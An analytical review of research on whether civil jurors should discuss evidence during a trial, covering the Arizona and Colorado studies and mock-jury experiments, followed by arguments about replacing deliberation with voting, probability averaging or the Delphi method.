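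Comparing the two groups also tends to understate any effect of discussion, because 31% of the juries with permission to talk said they never discussed the evidence before deliberation. Some had short trials with few breaks, some could not get everyone into the room at once, and some jurors did not believe what the judge had told them. In the other group, 14% of jurors admitted talking to other jurors about the case. If discussion reduced agreement with the judge by 15 points in the juries that talked, the two groups would differ by only about 10 points, even if every jury in the other group obeyed. Comparing only the juries that talked with those that did not would have undone the randomisation, because juries with longer and more complex trials were more likely to talk.

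Jurors who were allowed to talk about the case did not report forming opinions any earlier than jurors who were forbidden to. In both groups, about one in ten said they began to lean toward one side during the opening statements, and the two groups reported changing their minds about equally often. Some of these answers must be wrong, because 22% of the jurors who were forbidden to talk said they had changed direction during discussions with other jurors, but only 14% admitted having any such discussions. Some jurors probably confused these discussions with deliberation, which the questionnaire listed separately.

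Jurors who voted for the defendant started leaning and made up their minds earlier than those who voted for the plaintiff. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues suggest this is because the plaintiff has to prove the case. A juror who finds the plaintiff's witnesses unconvincing has little reason to wait for the defence's, while a careful juror who finds them convincing will want to hear the reply. If this explanation is right, many premature opinions in civil trials will favour the defendant, whereas critics of mid-trial discussion usually worry that it will help the plaintiff, who goes first.

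The clearest effect of the reform was on unanimity. Arizona requires only three-quarters of a civil jury to agree, and about 32% of the juries allowed to discuss the evidence early were unanimous, compared with 49% of the others. Complexity does not explain the gap, because the juries not allowed to talk had, by chance, slightly more complex cases, which should have made them less unanimous. Jurors who discussed the evidence also reported slightly more conflict (2.1 versus 1.9 on a seven-point scale). This difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how complex and close the case was, whether one or two jurors dominated, and whether the jury considered everyone's views.

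Neither supporters nor critics of early discussion had predicted less unanimity. Supporters hoped that talking would bring jurors together, while critics feared that it would make them share the same early bias. More dissent is some evidence against the critics' fear, though it could also mean that some jurors committed to a view during the trial and then refused to change their minds.

Being allowed to talk also affected how sure jurors said they were of their preferences when deliberation began. This effect is hard to interpret, because talking could make a juror more certain or less. She might become more certain because she had committed herself in front of the others, or because they had cleared up something that confused her. She might become less certain because she had heard their doubts.

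### What jurors said on camera

Diamond and colleagues filmed the discussions and deliberations of fifty civil juries in Tucson, because questionnaires can't show what jurors actually said to each other. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but the lawyers and litigants agreed in only 22% of eligible trials, so the cases may not have been typical.

The main comparison covers 42 trials that the researchers assigned at random. Jurors had permission to discuss the evidence during the trial in 30 of them and did not in the other 12. In two of the 30, jurors had no break in which to talk, which leaves 28 juries to compare with the 12. The comparison excludes eight unusually long or complex trials. Jurors in seven of those also had permission to talk, but not by random assignment. Adding these seven to the 28 gives 35 juries whose permitted discussions the researchers could study.

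The researchers divided the time when at least two jurors were in the jury room into ten-minute periods. Juries with permission to discuss the case did so in about half of these periods, and juries without permission did so in 14%. Eight of the twelve juries without permission commented on the case, but nearly always briefly. Jurors knew they were being filmed, which may have made them more obedient than usual. Even so, juries with permission broke the rule that everyone must be present, talking about the case in 28% of the periods when someone was missing.

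Much of the talk was useful. In five complex trials, the researchers took every question or disagreement about what a witness or document had said and compared the jurors' answer with the trial record. Their counts add up to 244 of these exchanges, of which 216 (89%) ended with the correct answer and only one with a clearly wrong answer. In most of the others, nobody replied or the researchers could not tell who was right. However, nearly two-thirds of all the questions and disagreements in these trials were about what to infer from the evidence, which can't be checked against a record. Without the earlier discussion, jurors might still have noticed some of the factual mistakes in deliberation.

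The researchers also counted early verdict statements. A statement counted only if the juror expressed a view on something the jury would have to decide, such as whether the defendant was negligent or whether a particular sum was too much. "He was driving fast" would not count unless the juror added that the defendant was therefore at fault. The researchers also counted attempts to get other jurors to state a verdict, such as asking whether anyone would award the plaintiff nothing.

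Of the 35 juries with permission to talk, 22 made early verdict statements, 201 in total. Only one of the 13 juries told not to talk made any, and its bailiff had mistakenly told the jurors during the last break that they could start deliberating. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. Permission to discuss the evidence led some jurors to also discuss the verdict, although they were instructed not to.

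An average of 2.5 jurors per jury made these statements, counting the 13 juries in which no one did. In the other 22, the average was four jurors, or about half of a typical eight-person jury. Six juries made more than half of the statements, and one jury in a motor accident case made 35. Other jurors sometimes objected, usually gently. The researchers counted 31 reminders to keep an open mind, in 12 of the 22 juries.

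Most of the statements favoured the defence. Of the 135 about liability (whether the defendant was legally responsible), 89 favoured the defendant, 34 the plaintiff, and 12 blamed both. Of the 35 about damages, 30 favoured the defendant. Yet plaintiffs won 22 of the 35 trials. If jurors' early statements had usually decided the verdict, defendants would probably have won more often. However, a few talkative juries made many of the statements, so the totals may not reflect most juries.

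Jurors made 79% of the statements after at least one defence witness had testified. (*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* gives this as a percentage of trials, but it is a percentage of statements.) In eight of the 22 juries, however, most of the statements came before any defence witness had testified. After one of these juries had heard the plaintiff, his doctor and two other witnesses, a juror asked whether they could reach a verdict now, and another juror suggested throwing the case out of court. They were impatient with the plaintiff, so in that trial the side that went first was the one with reason to worry about premature opinions.

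### Did early speakers stick to their views?

Some early verdict statements were openly tentative. One juror told the others that she was "leaning that way" but "reserving judgment" until she had seen a witness's videotaped testimony. Another said the defendant was "0% guilty in my mind", which sounds firmer, but that opinion might also have changed.

Jurors who gave a view on liability during the trial did not always keep it. Diamond and colleagues compared these early views with the positions the jurors took in deliberation. In 8 of 19 trials, at least one early speaker had changed position by the time they first gave a view in deliberation. By the final vote, at least one had changed position in 11 of 20 trials.

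These figures count trials rather than jurors, so they may make changes of mind look more common than they were. If four jurors on each jury speak early, and each independently has an 18% chance of changing position, about 55% of juries will include at least one who changes. The results are therefore compatible with most early speakers never changing their minds. Some who did change may have given in to the majority rather than been persuaded.

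Jurors who kept their view may also have done so because the later evidence supported it. In one trial, five jurors made twelve statements favouring the defence on liability and none favouring the plaintiff. The trial judge also thought the evidence favoured the defendant.

However, in 13 of the 21 trials where liability was disputed, the jury heard early statements for both sides, so a juror who disagreed with one early speaker often had an ally.

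### Did more discussion change who won?

Plaintiffs won 64% of the trials in which jurors were allowed to discuss the evidence before the end of the trial and 67% of the trials in which they were not. The table below shows this and other results for the randomly assigned trials.

| | Permission to talk (28 juries) | No permission (12 juries) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff won | 64% | 67% |
| Defendant won | 36% | 25% |
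| Jury hung | 0% | 8% |
| Jury was unanimous | 79% | 58% |
| First vote within ten minutes | 39% | 17% |
| Average length of deliberation | 91 minutes | 117 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the groups are too small to rule out an effect large enough to worry any court. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of trials that plaintiffs won when jurors were allowed to talk runs from a decrease of about 34 percentage points to an increase of about 30.

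The award sizes are even less informative. The average was about $32,000 when jurors were allowed to discuss the evidence early and $38,000 when they weren't, but the first figure excludes one award of $2.8 million, which would raise it to about $186,000.

Juries allowed to discuss the evidence during the trial were less often unanimous in the first Arizona experiment but more often unanimous in the second, the one with filmed trials. The first result is more reliable because it comes from four times as many trials.

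The judges in the filmed cases said how they would have decided. Among the trials for which they gave an answer, they agreed with the jury in 88% of the 25 in which jurors were allowed to talk about the evidence during the trial, and in about 68% of the 11 in which they were not. When judge and jury disagreed, in both groups, the judge would nearly always have found for the plaintiff while the jury found for the defendant. These results do not support the fear that talking during the trial makes juries too generous to plaintiffs, though a few different verdicts could have reversed the pattern.

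### When juries and judges disagreed

The most worrying result is that juries that made more early verdict statements disagreed with the trial judge more often. For 32 of the 35 juries allowed to discuss the evidence during the trial, the judge said which side he or she would have found for. Judges disagreed with none of the 11 juries that made no early statements, one of the 11 that made between one and six, and four of the 10 that made nine or more. If the disagreements were unrelated to early statements, there would be about a 2% chance that four or more of the five would fall among the 10 juries that made the most statements.

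But nobody assigned juries to make early statements, so close cases could explain both the statements and the disagreement with the judge. Across the study, judges and juries agreed on liability in 88% of the cases that the judge thought favoured one side, but in only 72% of those the judge rated as evenly balanced. Close cases may also give jurors more to argue about, which could lead to early statements.

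Diamond and colleagues therefore looked at the four disagreements individually. In one, a serious injury case with many witnesses, several jurors had made statements favouring the defence during the trial. The jury debated vigorously before finding for the defendant, with one juror voting for the plaintiff and another undecided. The judge would have made a substantial award, but rated the evidence as evenly balanced. In another, the early statements were evenly divided between the two sides. The jurors awarded the plaintiff a large sum. The judge would have sided with the defence, but again saw the case as a close one. There is little reason to blame the early statements in either case.

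The other two cases are harder to dismiss. Both involved motor accidents in which each driver may have been partly to blame. The law allows a jury to divide the fault, so a plaintiff who is partly responsible can still recover some of the damages. The jurors did not learn this until the closing arguments and the judge's final instructions. Before then, they seemed to believe that the plaintiff could recover nothing unless the defendant was entirely to blame. One juror asked, since both drivers were responsible, "why don't we just send them home?" Both juries found for the defendant, while the judge in each case would have awarded the plaintiff something.

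These jurors had reached a conclusion by applying the wrong law. This is close to what the Eighth Circuit feared in *Winebrenner*. They learned the correct rule from an instruction at the end, perhaps too late to change their minds.

We can't be sure that this happened. The jurors may have understood the instruction, applied it and concluded that the defendant was not at fault. If they did make a mistake, a ban on talking might not have prevented it, because each juror could have held the same false belief about the law without discussing it. Talking might have strengthened that belief by letting jurors confirm each other's error, but it could also have helped if even one of them had known the rule.

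Two other juries that were allowed to talk during the trial heard similar cases, but the lawyers explained in their opening statements that fault could be shared. The jurors' discussions showed that they understood this. They also made several early verdict statements, but both juries divided the fault. Four cases are too few to prove it, but they suggest that early opinions do more harm when jurors don't yet know which verdicts are available. Diamond and colleagues recommend telling jurors about shared fault at the start, whether or not they can talk during the trial.

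### Kerr and Jung's mock juries

Every real trial is different, so a difference in verdicts between small groups of trials can have many causes. Norbert Kerr, who also worked on the ballot experiment described earlier, and Jiin Jung avoided this problem in a 2018 experiment with mock juries deciding a civil case. Some juries could discuss the evidence briefly between the plaintiff's case and the defence's, while the others could not talk until deliberation.

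Allowing jurors to discuss the evidence during the trial changed the share of juries that found for the plaintiff by 26.5 percentage points, according to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, which quotes the paper at length.

If discussion made jurors commit to their first impressions, the evidence they heard before discussing the case should have had more influence. Kerr and Jung found that it had less. They were able to tell because early evidence could help either side. Unconvincing witnesses for the plaintiff can help the defendant, and a feeble defence can help the plaintiff. Kerr and Jung varied the strength of the defence's case but kept the two sides roughly balanced, so a weak defence followed a weak case for the plaintiff, and a strong defence followed a strong one.

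*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports that juries which had discussed the evidence halfway through the trial were much more likely to find for the plaintiff if they then heard a very weak defence than if they heard a very strong one. Among juries that had not discussed it, the difference was not statistically significant. These juries seem to have weighed the two halves of the trial more evenly.

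Kerr and Jung's preferred explanation is that jurors treated the evidence from before the mid-trial discussion as having "already been covered", so in deliberation they concentrated on what they had not yet talked about. This fits the finding that mock jurors respond to the number of arguments they hear for each verdict. If nobody repeats the arguments from the first half of the trial, most of the arguments in deliberation will come from the second half.

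Discussion might also make jurors so sure of their view of the earlier evidence, having checked it with each other, that they see no need to go back to it. Or it might make them listen more carefully afterwards. Jurors who had talked did say they paid more attention, but only to the part of the trial that followed, and they did not remember the evidence significantly better.

The experiment also casts doubt on one of the main benefits claimed for discussion, that it helps jurors understand the evidence. Jurors who talked halfway through the trial rated their understanding of the complex statistical evidence lower than jurors who did not. In the filmed Arizona trials, however, jurors who were allowed to talk rated expert testimony as easier to understand (5.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.65). Both results are jurors' own judgements of their understanding, and jurors who have just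 discovered that they disagree about a statistic may feel more confused even though they understand it better.

### How a bias can average out

Kerr and Jung argue that the results from mock and real juries could both be right, even though the real juries showed no overall effect on who won. A bias towards later evidence helps the defendant in some trials and the plaintiff in others, so it may leave the overall success rate of plaintiffs unchanged.

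Suppose a juror starts at even odds that the plaintiff is right. In one trial, the first half of the evidence doubles those odds and the second half halves them. A juror who gives both halves their full weight will end at 50%. If she has discussed the first half and now underweights it, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 2, she will end at about 41% and vote for the defendant. In another trial, the first half helps the defendant and the second half helps the plaintiff by the same amount. The same mistake will now take her to about 59%, and she will vote for the plaintiff. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, plaintiffs will win half the cases, as they would if fair jurors split evenly, but individual litigants will win or lose because of when the jury talked.

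However, the effects will not cancel out if each side's strongest evidence usually comes from its own witnesses. Discussion would then tend to help defendants, because their witnesses usually testify last. Most opponents of mid-trial discussion have feared that it would hurt defendants.

Comparing how often plaintiffs win is therefore a poor way to detect this bias. Agreement with the trial judge is a better measure, because a judge who weighs the evidence evenly will disagree more often with a biased jury, whichever side the bias favours. In the first Arizona experiment, the larger test, judges and juries agreed only slightly less often when juries were allowed to discuss the evidence during the trial.

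Even that experiment may have been too small to detect an effect like Kerr and Jung's. Suppose that juries agree with the judge 86% of the time without discussion, and that discussion reverses a quarter of verdicts at random. Agreement would then fall to 68% in juries that talk. If 31% of the juries allowed to discuss the evidence never do, average agreement in that group would be about 74%, which is 12 points lower than in the group not allowed to. The observed difference of only 4 points makes such an effect look unlikely, but the confidence interval extends to 15 points lower, so the experiment does not rule it out. The judge is also an imperfect standard, because judges, like jurors, may give too much weight to later evidence.

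### Would real juries show the same bias?

Kerr and Jung's mock juries had one short discussion, exactly halfway through the trial. This is a good test of whether discussion can affect a verdict, but real juries don't talk this way. In the filmed trials, juries allowed to discuss the evidence had an average of nearly eight breaks after hearing testimony. They talked in 43% of the available periods in the first half of the trial and 53% in the second.

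Frequent discussions could make the bias much smaller. If jurors treat whatever they have discussed as covered, little evidence will seem new at the end. Kerr and Jung accept that the effect should be weaker when the last discussion falls close to the start or the end of the trial. They also think the length of a discussion could matter, since it is hard to believe a very short one has covered everything.

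Real juries that are allowed to discuss the evidence early do so often but unevenly. By the time they began deliberation, the filmed juries with this permission had mentioned an average of 70% of the witnesses. They were most likely to talk about whoever had just testified. They mentioned a witness in 54% of the breaks immediately after that person's testimony and in 43% of later breaks. If the "already covered" account is right, jurors might be most likely to neglect evidence in deliberation if it came just before a long break. Nobody has tested this in real trials.

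Kerr and Jung also used evenly balanced cases, where a small change in emphasis can decide the verdict. The effect should usually matter less when one side's case is much stronger, though they note it could grow if the stronger evidence comes after the discussion.

They are less worried about using mock juries, because they say that making simulations more realistic rarely changes the results. That may be true for many findings, but researchers have repeatedly found a strong tendency to acquit in mock juries that real juries do not show. Real jurors may also be more willing to go back over the first week's evidence when someone's compensation depends on it.

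Kerr and Jung recommend keeping the ban on discussion for now. They considered having judges warn jurors not to treat earlier evidence as already covered, but doubt that a warning would work. Their experiment is a good reason not to assume that mid-trial discussion is harmless, but it gives less support for a ban in courts where juries talk throughout the trial, because it did not test ongoing discussion.

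Kerr and Jung also did not test the effect of early verdict statements. They controlled whether jurors could discuss the evidence, not whether anyone announced a verdict. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to give many mock juries the same case and the same opportunity to talk, and have someone state a verdict early in only some of them.

### Experience in Colorado

Courts have mostly relied on the Arizona experiments and on trial participants' opinions of the reform. In *Let's Give Them Something to Talk About*, a 2009 article in the University of Illinois Law Review, Jessica Bregant reviewed the arguments and the few existing studies in light of psychological research. She concluded that courts should allow mid-trial discussion because of its "vast benefits". She wrote nine years before Kerr and Jung's experiment, when the main evidence on verdicts came from studies of real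 trials, which had found no clear effect.

Colorado's pilot programme covered 53 trials. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports that 93% of jurors said discussions had helped them understand the evidence. Only 14% thought that discussions had encouraged jurors to make up their minds early, while 62% disagreed. Lawyers were more doubtful, and 37% strongly agreed that discussions had encouraged early decisions. Unlike the lawyers, the jurors were present for the discussions, but they may not have noticed that they had made up their minds early, or may not have wanted to admit it.

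The same article reports a survey of Colorado judges 25 years after the reform. Of the 31 who responded, 20 said they allowed discussions always or most of the time, and 11 said sometimes or never, even though the state's rules now allow discussion unless the judge finds a good reason to forbid it. Of the 27 who gave an opinion on whether discussions improve jurors' understanding and recall, 17 agreed that they do. Seventeen also agreed that discussions help juries reach a verdict more quickly. Judges who had refused to allow discussions said they worried about giving plaintiffs an advantage. The few lawyers who responded also expected plaintiffs to benefit, and nearly all were unaware of the research suggesting that defendants might.

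These answers show that many judges who use the practice like it, but not whether it changes verdicts. After a trial over a broken contract, one judge spoke to the jurors and concluded that they had formed preferences before hearing all the evidence, despite his repeated warnings. He said that in hindsight he would have forbidden discussion in that case, though he still supported it in general.

Some of the judges and lawyers shared the Eighth Circuit's concern about alternate jurors, who may join every discussion and then leave before deliberation. Researchers have largely ignored this problem. In one of the Arizona trials that Diamond and colleagues filmed, the only juror who had stated an early view on liability was the alternate, so the others had to reach a verdict without that juror after hearing the opinion.

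## Would juries judge better if they deliberated less freely?

If a few early speakers can sway a jury, and a fact that only one juror remembers may never come up, perhaps courts should limit how jurors talk to each other, or stop them talking altogether. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2017), in *Should juries deliberate?*, argues that they should. He objects to the unstructured deliberation most juries use, which has no fixed rules about who speaks, in what order, or when and how members vote.

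His theoretical premise is that many judgements are better than one when people make them independently, and that deliberation destroys this independence. His empirical premise is that groups often judge worse after free discussion than they would if someone simply combined their members' separate opinions. He concludes that juries should vote without discussion, average their opinions, or exchange them only under strict rules.

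The first premise is largely true, but it proves little, because discussion may improve each juror's judgement enough to make up for the lost independence. The argument therefore depends on the experiments, which support limiting discussion more strongly than they support banning it.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The theoretical premise relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question that has two possible answers, one of them right. The theorem has two conditions:

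- Competence: each member is more likely than not to choose the right answer, whichever answer that is.
- Independence: once we know which answer is right, learning that one member chose it tells us nothing about whether another member did.

If both conditions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. For an odd number n of members who each have a chance p of being right, that chance is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n.

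If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time in a group of eleven and 2% in a group of 101. So adding members makes a group's judgement worse if each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Now suppose half of all juries of eleven follow their first speaker. Those juries are right only 60% of the time, because their verdict depends on one juror's opinion, while the others are still right 75% of the time. The average falls to about 68%, which halves the benefit of having eleven jurors instead of one.

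Hedden also compares jurors to scientific tests. Two tests with the same result support a hypothesis more strongly if they are independent, and the biologist Richard Dawkins has used this point to argue against trial by jury. He suggested having two separate juries deliberate on each case and convicting only if both vote guilty. That would preserve some independence between the juries while still letting the jurors in each one talk.

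### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

Condorcet's theorem compares large groups with small ones, so it doesn't show whether groups judge better when they talk. Discussion can make jurors less independent, but it can also make them more competent.

Suppose again that half of all juries follow their first speaker, but that discussion also raises each juror's chance of being right from 60% to 65%. The juries that follow their first speaker would be right 65% of the time, and the other half, if decided by a majority of eleven independent jurors, would be right about 85% of the time. The average is 75%, the same as for eleven jurors who never spoke, so the gain of five percentage points per juror offsets the harm from half of the juries copying their first speaker.

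Hedden accepts this. He writes that it is an empirical question whether deliberation makes jurors competent enough to compensate. He adds that the theorem would not by itself justify using juries even if its conditions held. A judge who is right 80% of the time would beat our eleven independent jurors.

Preventing discussion doesn't guarantee independence either. The chapter *Independence Revisited* shows that a lack of interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Jurors who never talk to each other still hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead them all. Broncano-Berrocal and Carter point out in *Deliberation and Group Disagreement* that even a distracting heatwave can make voters' errors coincide.

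Hedden partly answers this. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, a very large jury that always reads it correctly will be right about guilt only 90% of the time. But jurors are legally required to decide whether the admissible evidence proves guilt, not whether the defendant did it, and they can judge that question independently even though they all see the same evidence. This is a good reply about shared evidence, but it doesn't deal with influences such as newspaper coverage or a lawyer's charm, which can make many jurors misread the evidence in the same way.

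More elaborate models don't produce a clear winner. In one by Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, which Broncano-Berrocal and Carter describe, members vote, see how the others voted, and revise their opinions, giving more weight to people they think are reliable. Large groups that did this found the truth about as well as they would have by majority vote, and they also reached a consensus. However, the model assumes that members have shared all their evidence before they start, which groups with hidden profiles fail to do.

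Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, analyses jurors who can choose how much effort to put into getting their own decision right. If effort is not too burdensome, it is better for juries above a certain size to deliberate and for smaller ones to vote without talking. This is a problem for Hedden, who sees the chance to have much larger juries as an advantage of abolishing deliberation, because in Guha's model large juries are the ones that should deliberate.

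### Problems where someone can show the answer

Discussion most clearly helps with problems where one person can prove to the others that an answer is right. Psychologists call these problems intellective. They include arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about what someone said.

Suppose eleven people work on a puzzle that each has a 30% chance of solving. If they vote without talking, a majority will have the right answer only about 8% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them has solved it is 98%. If that person can always convince the rest, the group will be right 98% of the time, even though most members usually begin with the wrong answer. Voting without discussion can't do this, because someone who has a proof gets one vote like everyone else.

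Real groups usually outperform individuals on these problems but fall short of their best members, according to earlier reviews summarised by Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) in *Bias in Judgment*. Collins reports in *Group deliberation* that a 1982 review of fifty years of research found that the typical group did as well as its second-best member.

These comparisons are slightly biased in favour of discussion. A group that beats its average member might still do worse than a majority vote or an average of the same members' answers, and Hedden's argument depends on how discussion compares with those methods.

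Kerr and colleagues say that a problem is intellective only if there is a correct way to solve it that group members know or will accept once someone explains it. A verdict is only partly this kind of problem. Jurors can settle what a witness said if one of them remembers it well or has notes, and the Arizona jurors on film corrected nearly all of their factual mistakes. But jurors often have no agreed method for weighing a nervous witness against a blurred photograph, and none of them can prove to the others that a driver was careless or that a doubt is reasonable.

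Even for memory, the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Waiving jury deliberation* (Poama, 2020) reviews the research. In Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's mock-jury study, individual jurors remembered the testimony with 59% accuracy, while deliberating juries reached 93%. But in 2002 Pritchard and Keenan found that deliberation improved recall by only 1% for central facts and 6% for peripheral ones. They suggested that confident jurors were slightly more likely to control the discussion but did not always have the best memories. Hedden adds that discussion made jurors more confident whether or not they were right.

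### When groups magnify bias

If all the jurors share a prejudice, it is less obvious that talking will help. Kerr and colleagues looked for studies that had measured the same bias in individuals and groups. They found fewer than thirty, covering fifteen biases, seven of which had only one study each.

Groups were more prone than individuals to some biases and less prone to others. They were more inclined to keep investing in something because they had already spent money on it, and misleading arguments by lawyers had more effect on mock juries than on individual jurors. Groups were slightly less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out. Deliberation more often increased than reduced the bias caused by information jurors should ignore, such as a defendant's looks. Some of the apparent differences may come from the size of the studies. 240 people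 make only forty juries of six, so a bias of the same size is harder to detect in juries than in individuals.

Kerr and colleagues used social decision schemes to explain why the results vary. Whether groups are more biased than individuals depends partly on how strong the case is. If the majority of eleven jurors decides, a bias that raises each juror's chance of convicting from 50% to 60% raises the jury's chance by 25 points. But if the evidence is so strong that the same bias raises each juror's chance from 85% to 95%, the jury's chance rises by less than half a point, because a majority would almost certainly have convicted anyway.

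A later study, *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999), tested this explanation. Poama reports that deliberation reduced bias only when the chance of conviction was very high or very low, and increased it when the chance was moderate. This is worrying for real juries, because a bias is most likely to change the verdict when the case is close.

But it isn't clearly a reason to prefer silent voting, because counting votes magnifies a shared bias even if the jurors never talk. Hedden cites the amplification of bias as evidence against deliberation, but it counts against deliberation only if talking magnifies the bias more than voting would. In experiments reported in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, majority rule combined people's information well on some problems, but on the hardest ones it did not reduce their individual biases.

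Other mock-jury studies in Poama's review point in both directions:

- Two studies found that deliberating juries were better at ignoring evidence that the judge had ruled inadmissible. In two others, deliberation helped jurors to ignore such evidence from the prosecution but not from the defence.
- In one study, jurors who deliberated were better at spotting flawed scientific testimony, though some may just have given in to more attentive colleagues. An earlier study of death penalty sentencing found a very weak effect at best.
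- Robert MacCoun found in 1990 that a defendant's good looks influenced jurors only after they had deliberated. In 2008 Patry found that deliberation seemed to remove a bias in favour of an attractive defendant.

The evidence doesn't support Poama's conclusion that deliberation and voting are, on the whole, equally reliable. The results conflict, so we don't know which is better in general, and one may still be much better for a particular kind of case.

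### Damage awards and other numbers

Hedden's strongest experimental evidence concerns punitive damages, which a civil jury can award, in addition to compensation, to punish a defendant. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. Jurors gave their own judgements before deliberating.

Juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured before deliberating. According to Hedden, 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most generous member had initially wanted. Deliberation also made awards less predictable. If courts had taken the median of the jurors' private figures, similar cases would have received more similar awards.

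Schkade and colleagues attribute the increase to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to send a large company a message can always suggest a bigger number. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale instead of choosing a dollar amount, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

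This is good evidence that courts should not let juries set punitive damages by free discussion. It is weaker evidence about guilt, because a dollar award has no upper limit, while a jury deciding guilt can't go further than "guilty". Hedden acknowledges this difference but thinks deliberation probably makes criminal verdicts less predictable too, because the choice of foreman, the order of speakers and the way of voting could all affect the result. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence. More predictable verdicts also aren't necessarily more accurate, since a jury that convicted everyone would be perfectly predictable.

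Most of the famous successes of silent groups also involve numbers. At a country fair in the early 1900s, nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging works because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. We can learn little about discussion from this contest, because nobody had the same people talk it over and guess again.

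Lorenz and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked people to estimate answers to factual questions several times and showed some of them other participants' estimates. Seeing these made people's answers more alike but didn't make the group more accurate. The participants couldn't discuss their reasons, so they were more like jurors announcing their verdicts in turn than jurors examining the evidence.

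Discussion improved accuracy, however, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), by Navajas and colleagues. Members of an audience answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in small groups. The average of the groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Discussion can therefore improve a crowd's estimate if separate groups hold separate discussions, much as in Dawkins's proposal for two juries. But a court normally has only one jury, so no other group can offset its mistakes. The questions also had numerical answers, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out.

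### Voting without discussion

The simplest alternative is a secret ballot with no discussion. Hedden wrote that he knew of no jurisdiction where juries reach verdicts without deliberating, but Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, names classical Athens and modern Brazil as places that have banned deliberation and required secret votes. These examples show that the procedure is workable, but not whether it is accurate.

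Independent voting would not work if verdicts had to be unanimous. Suppose the evidence is strong enough that each of twelve jurors independently has a 90% chance of voting to convict. All twelve will do so only 28% of the time, but at least ten will do so 89% of the time. Hedden therefore suggests requiring ten or eleven votes to convict, and he would prefer an acquittal to a hung jury when there are fewer.

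He thinks the usual defence of unanimity is circular. Courts make jurors deliberate so that they can agree, then defend requiring agreement by saying it makes them deliberate more thoroughly. He may be right, but the US Supreme Court has since ruled out convictions by divided juries, so American criminal courts could not adopt his proposal as it stands.

Larger juries could replace some of the protection that unanimity gives defendants. Hedden suggests that 23 votes out of 24 might be harder to get than 12 out of 12. If jurors vote independently, this depends on how strong the case is. If each juror has an 80% chance of voting to convict, a jury of 12 will unanimously convict about 7% of the time, and at least 23 out of 24 jurors will vote to convict about 3% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, the figures are 54% and 66%. The larger jury is better at telling strong cases from weaker ones,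 as Condorcet's theorem would lead us to hope, but it would take up the time of twice as many citizens.

Poama describes a version that gives jurors a chance to think again. They vote privately and learn only whether enough of them agree for a verdict, not how many voted each way. They then vote on whether their decision is final, and if too few say yes, they vote again. A juror can't follow the majority when she reconsiders, because she doesn't know whether she is in the minority. But she learns nothing new about the case between votes, so if she has misremembered the date of a phone call, she will probably misremember it in the second round too.

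### Averaging probabilities

Voting gives a juror who is barely convinced the same weight as one who is certain. Courts could instead ask each juror how likely the defendant is to be guilty and average the answers.

There is also a theorem behind this. If error is the squared distance from the truth, the error of the average estimate equals the individuals' average error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a defendant is guilty, so the correct probability of guilt is 1, and three jurors estimate it at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average about 0.117, and the variance of their estimates is about 0.027. The average estimate is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09, which is 0.117 minus 0.027.

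The group's estimate can therefore never be worse than its members' estimates are on average. The theorem is true of any set of estimates, including ones that jurors make after a long discussion, so although it is a reason to average jurors' opinions, it doesn't support preventing discussion beforehand.

The court would still need a threshold for conviction. Hedden says that legal scholars, when pressed, usually put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95% or more. Suppose eleven jurors say 99% and the twelfth says 40%. The average is about 94%, so the defendant goes free. One eccentric or dishonest juror could block a conviction almost as easily as under a rule of unanimity. Using the median, which would still be 99%, would solve this problem, but the court would then also ignore a lone juror who had noticed something important.

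People may cope with numbers better than lawyers expect. In a 1985 experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton, participants who were given standards of proof as probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91% found against the defendant less often as the standard rose, as they should. The effect was considerably weaker when the three standards were expressed in the usual legal phrases.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Each member of a group gives a judgement anonymously. An organiser then shows everyone a summary of the answers, and the members answer again. The organiser can repeat this before combining the last set of answers by voting or averaging.

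Everyone answers at the same time, so nobody can start a cascade by speaking first, and the answers are anonymous, so no juror has to disagree with a forceful colleague face to face. But the second-round answers are not independent, since each juror has seen what the others think. If Hedden is willing to recommend Delphi, independence can't be essential to his case. He objects instead to the way jurors influence each other in free discussion.

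He cites several studies and reviews in which Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that talked freely and than simple averages of first answers, along with one 1973 study in which Delphi did badly. One of the early RAND trials used short-range predictions and questions with answers in an almanac. Such questions are useful for measuring accuracy because researchers can check answers that the participants don't know, but they don't require participants to decide which of two witnesses is lying, as jurors may have to.

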